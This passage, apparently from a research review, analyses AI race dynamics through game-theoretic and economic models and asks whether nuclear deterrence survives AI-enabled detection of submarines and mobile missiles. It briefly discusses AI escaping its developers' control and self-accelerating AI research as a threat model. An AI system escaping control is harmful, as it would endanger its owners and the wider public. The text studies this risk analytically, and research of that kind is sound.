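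Hidden progress also affects when agreements are possible. In other work, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to make a deal when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it, whereas an early deal relies on milder punishments such as sanctions. A state that expects a generous offer later will refuse the early one and keep working. A follower in AI might refuse limits today for the same reason, which is a reason not to rely on an early offer alone.

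In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Bargaining models support the openness, which can deter a secret build-up, but not the speed. A faster race makes each shift in power larger, and Powell shows that a large, rapid shift can cause war even when both sides have complete information. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, objects that racing also leads developers to cut corners on safety and security.

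Uncertainty about a rival's goals can help keep the peace. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. If the declining state responds with limited containment short of war, a hostile rising state gains less from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. The declining state can then forgo preventive war even when the shift in power is large. American controls on chip exports are roughly this kind of containment, although so far they have been meant more to slow China than to test its intentions.

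*Demonstrating Restraint* applies both sides of this reasoning to an American lead in AI. It identifies two obstacles to a credible promise of restraint. The gains from breaking the promise might be so large that even an aggressive government would keep it until it had overwhelming power. Intentions might also change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones. But a rival would start a preventive war only if it thought that a decisive strategic advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival gave each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of losing its independence at one in eight. Fairly modest reassurance might then be enough to keep the peace.

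### Two games in one race

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models several teams deciding how much safety to give up to finish first. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) credit that model with showing how capability, hostility and uncertainty affect the risk of disaster. They add countries' potential gains and losses to these factors.

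In the RAND game, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*, which includes what it gains as the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

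The table gives one country's expected payoff. The last two columns use the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2.

| | Formula | Low risk, *c* = 1 | High risk, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, rival careful | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 2 |
| It is careful, rival accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 2.6 | −0.4 |

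With low risk, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating against a careful rival, which is 2.4 in the example. When the risk is high, the loss from accelerating exceeds that gain, and the countries are in a coordination game, in which each is careful if it expects the other to be careful and accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate. An agreement can then last without punishments, as long as each side believes the other is complying.

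The same numbers determine how much trust each side needs. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back too is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. In the high-risk example, this is 2.4/4, or 60 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe (*c*) were 24, 10 percent would be enough. Greater danger therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, but only if both governments recognise it.

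Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the risks in the same way. If one instead puts the cost at 1 and the other at 4, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second, knowing this, will accelerate too. A single government that is confident AI is safe can therefore start a race with one that is not.

### Repeated choices

Countries can change pace as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With probability *p*, a round ends without AGI, and each country collects a smaller return from ordinary progress. Suppose each country has to pick one pace and keep it. Both being careful is then stable if

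((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

Here *C* is the interim return when both countries are careful, and *F* is what a country earns by accelerating alone. In the low-risk example, the bracket equals 1.4. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to return about 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to return 1.4 more. This condition is hard to meet because companies that release better models sooner usually earn more from them.

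Countries have a better chance of staying careful if they can respond to each other. In the study's "grim trigger" strategy, both are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the earlier low-risk example, ignoring interim returns, a country that cheats gives up 1. If AGI arrives before the other side responds, the cheater also gains 2.4, for a net gain of 1.4. Otherwise the race resumes and it is left with the loss of 1. Cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than about a 42 percent chance of arriving in that round.

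The length of a round is in effect the time it takes to catch a cheater. Suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year. The agreement fails if states need a year to detect acceleration, but it can hold if they need three months, because the chance of AGI arriving in that time is about 16 percent. Fast detection could therefore sustain an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma, though less reliably as AGI gets closer. Repetition does not help if both sides know which round will be the last, because each will cheat in that round and, expecting this, in every earlier one.

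### Sabotage and shared catastrophe

Governments that are losing a race can also try to slow the leader. Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, which they play only once, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope that the threat of sabotage will deter bids for dominance, but in this game both sides carry out the sabotage and end up poorer.

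Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Only the last version, in which the dangers of misuse, loss of control and proliferation accumulate for both sides, creates conditions that could support cooperation, mainly on keeping the technology from spreading further.

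Repeated play makes rivalry worse in Root's games, but in Abraham and colleagues' study it can support restraint if AGI is far enough away and the payoff from the careful path is high enough. In both studies, a shared risk of catastrophe improves the prospects for cooperation. That agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both studies build the shared cost into the payoffs, and a large enough cost would make restraint attractive in almost any such game.

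### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both and examine what would happen to a state that tried to win the race.

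If a state raced for a lead in advanced AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and have reason to attack, perhaps with cyber or conventional strikes that they hoped to keep limited. The state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. It could try to work in secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the state might lose. Rendall and colleagues, who take up this argument, add that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

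A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. A decisive advantage requires extremely fast improvement, which is when losing control is most likely. A system that could defeat a superpower's forces would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. Amadori and colleagues also warn that even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge might end democracy in the winning country.

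Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", the same coordination game as in the RAND study, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to race. Whether they are right depends on how a government compares winning alone with mutual restraint. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 1, a victory without disaster at 1.5, and any of the three disasters at 0. It will then prefer restraint if it thinks the chance of disaster is above one third. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, trying to win alone has an expected value of 1.2, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

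The argument is strong against people who expect a decisive advantage and assume that rivals will let them gain it. It is weaker if the expected advantage is large but incomplete, because rivals would then have less reason to attack and developers might have more time to keep control. It also does not show that a state should stop if its rival will not. Stopping alone would end the danger from the state's own project but not from its rival's, and the rival might succeed.

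### How much depends on the assumed payoffs

A modeller's choice of payoffs can make a race inevitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so any country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure by definition. The paper concludes that competition drives safety spending down to the minimum. But its formula gives no direct weight to a catastrophe that would harm both countries. The RAND study includes such a catastrophe, and this is why its model is a coordination game. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium under its stronger conditions, but may be one of several under weaker ones.

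The most important quantity in the RAND condition is *A* − *B*, the difference between coming first and coming second. It may be small if a delay of months does followers little harm, and enormous if progress is so fast that those months are decisive. Fearon argues, in Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If he is right, *A* − *B* is too small to create a prisoner's dilemma even at a moderate level of risk, though a government that disagreed with him might still race.

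The model also assumes that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, so accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival however terrible the catastrophe would be. If a second racer added more than 2.4 to the cost in the low-risk example, the best reply would be to hold back. Each country would then want to race only if the other did not, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues mention this added cost as a possible extension of their model. It would give a worried government a reason to slow down alone, but it would also give a bold one a reason to be the first to commit to racing.

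### More than two players

The RAND study and Root's games include only two countries, but several states and many companies could develop advanced AI. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, adding teams can increase the danger, because each team has more competitors to beat and may give up more safety to win.

Trust is also harder to maintain in a larger group. A country that is 90 percent sure of one rival's restraint is above the 60 percent threshold in the high-risk example. If it is 90 percent sure of each of five rivals independently, the chance that all five hold back is only 59 percent. Racing also becomes a less useful punishment, since it harms the countries that kept the agreement as well as the one that cheated. The members would need a penalty that affects only the cheater, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

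It is less clear how adding players affects preventive war. A third power could gain while two others fought, giving both a reason not to fight. Several threatened states might also share the burden of attacking a leader, or each might wait for another to take the risk. A leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to satisfy all of them, because any one of them could start a war if it felt desperate enough.

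## Models of when a lead keeps growing

Countries have a stronger incentive to race if a lead in AI would grow rather than shrink, because a growing lead increases the advantage of coming first over coming second. Leads in technology have usually shrunk. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about his research, Tobias Sytsma of RAND notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded as other countries copied the technology. Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of American ones, which fits this pattern. But several researchers argue that a lead in AI could keep growing even if progress is gradual.

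### Hoarded ideas

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an early version of this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepts that AI progress may resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during industrialisation could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. If AI progress is that much faster, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough.

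A project could gain such a lead even if its rivals together discovered far more. In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project can use every published idea as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead. He doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because people would still be doing them. AI companies can also go for years without making a profit, so they need not sell what they discover. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even with gradual progress.

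This argument confuses a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as Kokotajlo later acknowledged. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers 10 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If research becomes ten times as fast, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 secrets give the leader less than four months. Kokotajlo reckons that a project needs a three-year lead at that pace, so the leader would need another 270 secrets. The leader will also discover ideas faster, but if most of its progress comes from published work that its rival can also use, its lead in time will shrink.

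Keeping secrets for that long would also be difficult. Britain passed laws to keep its industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took it abroad. Kokotajlo answers that a whole economy leaks more than one AI project does. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" as progress sped up. They do publish less than they did, but they still compete to sell access to their models.

### Growth that feeds on itself

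Tom Davidson's argument, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), is about economic growth. Two economies that grow by the same percentage each year stay in the same proportion. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. Its growth rate then rises as its economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

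Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k sets the strength of the feedback. Take k = 0.01 and two economies of sizes 2 and 1, which begin by growing at 2 and 1 percent a year. After 40 years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller, and after 48 years it is 26 times the size. In year 50 the formula gives it infinite output, so the equation can only describe a limited period.

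Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow more as one economy than as separate ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and it would need more than half to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries had the same AI and traded among themselves. Davidson considers that share possible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if every country's output temporarily fell to a third of its previous level, their shares would stay the same, and a government whose economy was about to start doubling every year might accept the loss.

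Davidson finds copying a more convincing objection. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for instance, and German factories would then make the new robots. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the world would have to ban its companies from making such sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of democracies extending today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

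A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of those resources. If it couldn't, claiming them would preserve its lead without enlarging it.

### Whether copying can keep up

In a forum discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how easily other countries could copy the leader. Kokotajlo held that if AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take its products apart and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks, because AI would replace researchers whom spies could recruit. Davidson answered that the copiers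 would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since copiers start with clues.

Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had superintelligence, while Davidson had assumed that followers were a few months behind or could buy the leader's AI. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and he agreed that copying could be too slow. But he expected software progress to level off eventually. Followers would then get equally good AI and might have years to catch up while the leader was still building factories and robots. Kokotajlo thought the industrial expansion would already be well under way by then.

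The outcome therefore depends largely on how fast machines can build more machines. In the Forethought article, Davidson considers an extreme case where a single company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and tries to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If its capital doubled every month, it would succeed in nine months. If it doubled every year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years, and by then rivals would probably have comparable AI. He later added that he had come to find faster doubling more plausible, because a software explosion might come first.

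### Sytsma's model of two economies

Sytsma's full RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), combines several of these mechanisms in one model. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening an initial lead, so that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends more on whether the gap is growing than on how large it is, so even a modest gap may qualify if it keeps growing, but not a large one that is closing.

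The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can fully replace human workers. Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A log gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in capital per person, Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz is the gap in how much AI labour each side has deployed. Suppose the leader has technology twice as good and, thanks to AI, twice as much effective labour per person. Its income starts at 2.6 times the follower's and rises to four times once investors have built the capital to match.

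Four equations give each gap's yearly change, marked with a prime. Δh is the gap in hardware, such as chips and data centres.

Δx′ = φ + λ_x Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

Δh′ = ψ + μ Δy + λ_h Δh

Δκ′ = δ(Δy − Δκ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ_x | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
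| λ_z | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much technology improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

λ_x is negative when the technology gap tends to shrink because followers copy, and positive when the leader's AI improves its successors so fast that the gap is self-reinforcing. The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The last equation applies only when capital adjusts slowly, at the rate δ at which old capital wears out. When capital adjusts quickly, investors close the difference between Δκ and Δy at once.

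### When the gap closes

Suppose the head start is over, capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful. The gap then closes if two conditions hold:

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x λ_z > βρ

For the gap to close, the two self-feedbacks must sum to less than zero, and their product must be larger than the product of the two cross-feedbacks, β and ρ. If both self-feedbacks are −0.2, their product is 0.04. Cross-feedbacks of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, so the gap closes, and the log gap halves about every seven years. Cross-feedbacks of 0.3 have a product of 0.09, so the log gap eventually doubles about every seven years, which squares the ratio between the two incomes each time.

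The next table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, starting from log gaps of 0.2 in both technology and deployment.

| Years after the head start | Cross-feedbacks of 0.1 | Cross-feedbacks of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 19 |
| 30 | 1.0 | about 3,100 |

In the right-hand column, neither advantage would last by itself, but both grow because deployment improves the technology and better technology leads to more deployment. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. A decisive economic advantage therefore does not require an intelligence explosion. The figure for year 30 is hard to take literally, and he notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at a very large but finite size.

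A hardware shortage weakens the flywheel but creates another route to dominance. The leader cannot deploy more AI than its hardware allows, but it can spend its extra income on more hardware. In that case the gap grows if

βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ)

With λ_x and λ_h at −0.2 and β at 0.3, μ has to be above 0.08, which in Sytsma's scaling means devoting roughly 8 percent of national output to AI infrastructure. He puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of output, so dominance by this route would take something like a wartime mobilisation. Even with μ at 0.1, the top of his range, the log gap would take about 23 years to double. Slow capital adjustment delays the growth of an income gap but can't reverse it.

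### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. In every scenario, the gap closed in 20 to 24 percent of runs and grew in the rest, though often slowly. The table below gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio in 20 years.

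| Head start | Capital adjusts fast | Capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but barely changed how often the gap closed. The head start widens the initial gap, but the feedbacks determine whether it then grows.

In the essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap. Of these, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λ_x, meaning that technology reinforced itself. Another 80 reached the gap through reinvestment in hardware. Only two reached it through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years in the runs with a positive λ_x and 14.5 years in the others.

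### Why these shares are not probabilities

The results depend heavily on the range for λ_x. Sytsma drew λ_x uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value makes the gap grow, whatever the other values in the table are. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were bound to diverge.

Splitting the runs by the sign of λ_x is more informative. Roughly 78 percent of those with a positive λ_x reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of those with a negative one. For a reader who expects copying to outweigh self-improvement, the 5 percent is therefore the relevant figure, rather than the headline ones. It is still not a probability, because Sytsma had no evidence about β and ρ and let them range from zero to one. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years.

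The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess based on several other guesses. Sytsma assumes that software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a log growth rate of 1.4 a year. He also assumes that only the leader automates its AI research, that this makes its software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives 0.53, which he rounds down. But this number is the amount the log gap would grow in a year, whereas λ_x is growth per unit of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the log gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

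*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly AI now speeds up its own development, and how strong that effect must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort (about 1), how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms (about 6.5). A one-point rise on Epoch's capability index would therefore have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. The paper's rough estimate is that a one-point rise has made it 9 percent more productive since coding agents came into use, and that this effect is growing.

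The comparison is sensitive to the first quantity, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year. If that estimate is right and inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their 9 percent, and AI progress would already be sustaining itself. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful elsewhere, in which case the wider economy, and with it the income gap, would lag behind.

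Self-sustaining progress would widen the log gap even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. Whether the follower fell more months behind would depend on how quickly it could copy the leader's methods.

Sytsma may underestimate how quickly followers can copy AI models. With his most negative λ_x, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month through diffusion, which would halve the gap in under seven months. At that rate, with λ_z still at −0.2, the gap would grow only if both cross-feedbacks were above about 0.5, rather than 0.2.

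Gan chose this rate, rather than measuring it, to fit a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, but as the gap narrows there is less to copy, so the follower gains more slowly. Gan's model covers only the most advanced AI, whereas Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, where companies take longer to adopt new methods. The short lags measured so far between American and Chinese models are closer to Gan's assumptions, but they don't show how quickly factories or public services would follow.

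### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tests what a follower could do to counter a growing gap. He takes the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and changes the equations from the moment the leader became five times as rich as the follower. One set of changes, "full-stack denial", represents measures that slow the leader's research and hardware accumulation, such as tight controls on advanced chips. The other, "ecosystem containment", represents standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

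| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | Self-reinforcing technology | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against reinvestment in hardware because it weakens several links in the loop at once, though the right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs. It fails against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma assumes it can do little. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, so a value of 0.30 falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps growing. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would perform better in the model, but it might be seen as an act of war.

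He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about 25 percent of runs if it began early, about twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, a moderate delay made strong denial only slightly less effective, and force mattered a great deal, since strong denial begun at a fivefold gap succeeded three times as often as weak denial begun at the same point.

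Acting early is also hard because a gap that will close may look just like one that will grow. In the worked example above, the leader starts 1.5 times as rich as its rival in both columns, and the difference between the columns becomes obvious only after ten years. Sytsma advises governments to track how fast countries deploy AI, how much they reinvest in hardware and how much their models improve through use, as well as whose model is best. Those signs might show earlier whether a gap will grow or close, but a government that acted on them would sometimes provoke a rival whose lead was about to fade.

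It isn't clear how a follower could impose such measures on a country five times as rich. Today the leader, the United States, restricts chip sales to the follower. A follower would need to control something the leader could not do without, or get help from the countries that supplied it. In the forum discussion, Davidson gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo doubts that ASML could hold out against a company with superintelligence, which might steal its data, hire away its staff or buy it.

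### What the model leaves out

Sytsma's model has only two blocs and no alliances, so it can't represent ASML's choice. If the leader produced 40 percent of world output, all the other countries together would still be the larger economy, provided they shared their technology. Kokotajlo argues that sharing AI research is harder than organising an embargo, because progress depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. His objection would weaken as AI took over more of the research, since allies can copy a model more easily than a team of researchers.

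Trade could widen or narrow the gap. A follower that bought the leader's AI would get much of the benefit without developing its own, and its government could tax the factories that used it. But cheap imports might discourage the follower from building its own AI industry, and the leader could later cut off the supply. Sytsma also assumes that each bloc uses its resources efficiently. In practice, rival companies inside the leading country might sell abroad the technology that kept their country ahead.

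The models also leave out war. A follower that expected its position to keep getting worse would have a motive to attack preventively, as bargaining models describe, and in most of the simulated runs it would have years to act. Davidson deliberately sets military intervention aside. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with a large enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacks or blockades it. Sytsma takes no position on whether the leader could turn its wealth into military dominance.

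Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its owners intend. Katzke and Futerman argue that very fast improvement makes AI harder to control. If they are right, Sytsma's assumption is least likely to hold in the runs with a strongly positive λ_x, where the leader also has its largest economic lead.

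## Would nuclear deterrence hold between powers with unequal or equal AI?

In models of economic growth, one country can become many times richer than another, but wealth does not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, and they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. To dominate such a rival, an AI leader would also have to remove the rival's second-strike capability.

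James Fearon explains why in his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, and a government usually cares most about its own survival.

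On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also stop the rival's leaders from ordering retaliation, or intercept the missiles that survived.

### How few surviving warheads are enough

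Glaser (2025) estimates in *The End of MAD?* that tens to low hundreds of warheads could inflict society-destroying damage. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200. The next table shows what an attacker would have to achieve against a rival with 300 weapons to avoid such damage, assuming that each weapon carries one warhead and that the chance of destroying each is independent of the others.

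| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none arrives if defences stop 90% of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost zero | 5% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

An attacker that can destroy 99 percent of its rival's nuclear weapons will still almost certainly suffer retaliation unless it also has good missile defences. In a real attack, failures to destroy weapons would also not be independent of each other. If the attacker's AI mistook decoys for launchers, a whole class of weapons might survive, and no rehearsal could reveal the mistake.

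*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how much a state must stand to gain before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, the gain has to exceed 102 when π is 50 percent, about 12 when π is 90 percent and about 2 when π is 99 percent. AI that made a leader feel certain of success would therefore be dangerous even if the leader was wrong. For an AGI race, the model instead assumes that the loser can't retaliate. But the loser would still have its submarines, so the assumption holds only if AGI can neutralise them.

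Strategists disagree about whether an incomplete first strike would be useful. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be useless, since the remaining 10 percent could devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a government accepts the case for damage limitation, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a complete, or "splendid", first strike possible.

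### Submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. AI could combine faint sonar signals with readings from magnetic detectors, which sense steel hulls, and from satellites, which might detect a submarine's slight wake on the surface. But modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that the range at which passive sonar, which only listens, can detect a submarine seems to be shrinking despite better signal processing. A more sensitive algorithm also produces more false alarms, and the submarine's owner can add decoys and jamming.

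Geography helps the defender too. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs nearer home, in waters that their aircraft, ships and mines protect. New sensors are easier to install and maintain in home waters than off a distant enemy's coast, so Stefanick expects the sensors to do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over the next 20 years. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, states could put missile submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal, out of reach of enemy vessels.

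The most recent detailed assessment is also reassuring. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) judges that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum and space-based sensors, only AI processing of passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually.

But submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic. Graham and Singer report in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a network of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. The network would cover only part of the ocean open to American missile submarines, but it could help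 China guard its own submarines.

### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which are easier to find than submarines. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial fleet of more than 150 satellites that photographs the whole Earth every day. AI can examine all these images, which are too many for analysts to look at, and could greatly reduce the area that an attacker would have to bomb.

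A defender can protect mobile missiles from radar satellites cheaply. It can hang nets over roads, build decoys, drive the launchers faster or, in a war, shoot down satellites. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that such methods would probably prevent the satellites from seriously threatening the missiles.

Recent wars give some reason to doubt this. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's campaign against Iranian missiles and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, and argues that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable than their numbers suggest. But neither attacker had to destroy every missile or bomber. Iran still fired missiles at Israel, and Israel could endure them because they carried conventional explosives. Mobile missiles are probably most vulnerable in peacetime, when Russia and China keep them in known garrisons.

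### Missile defence

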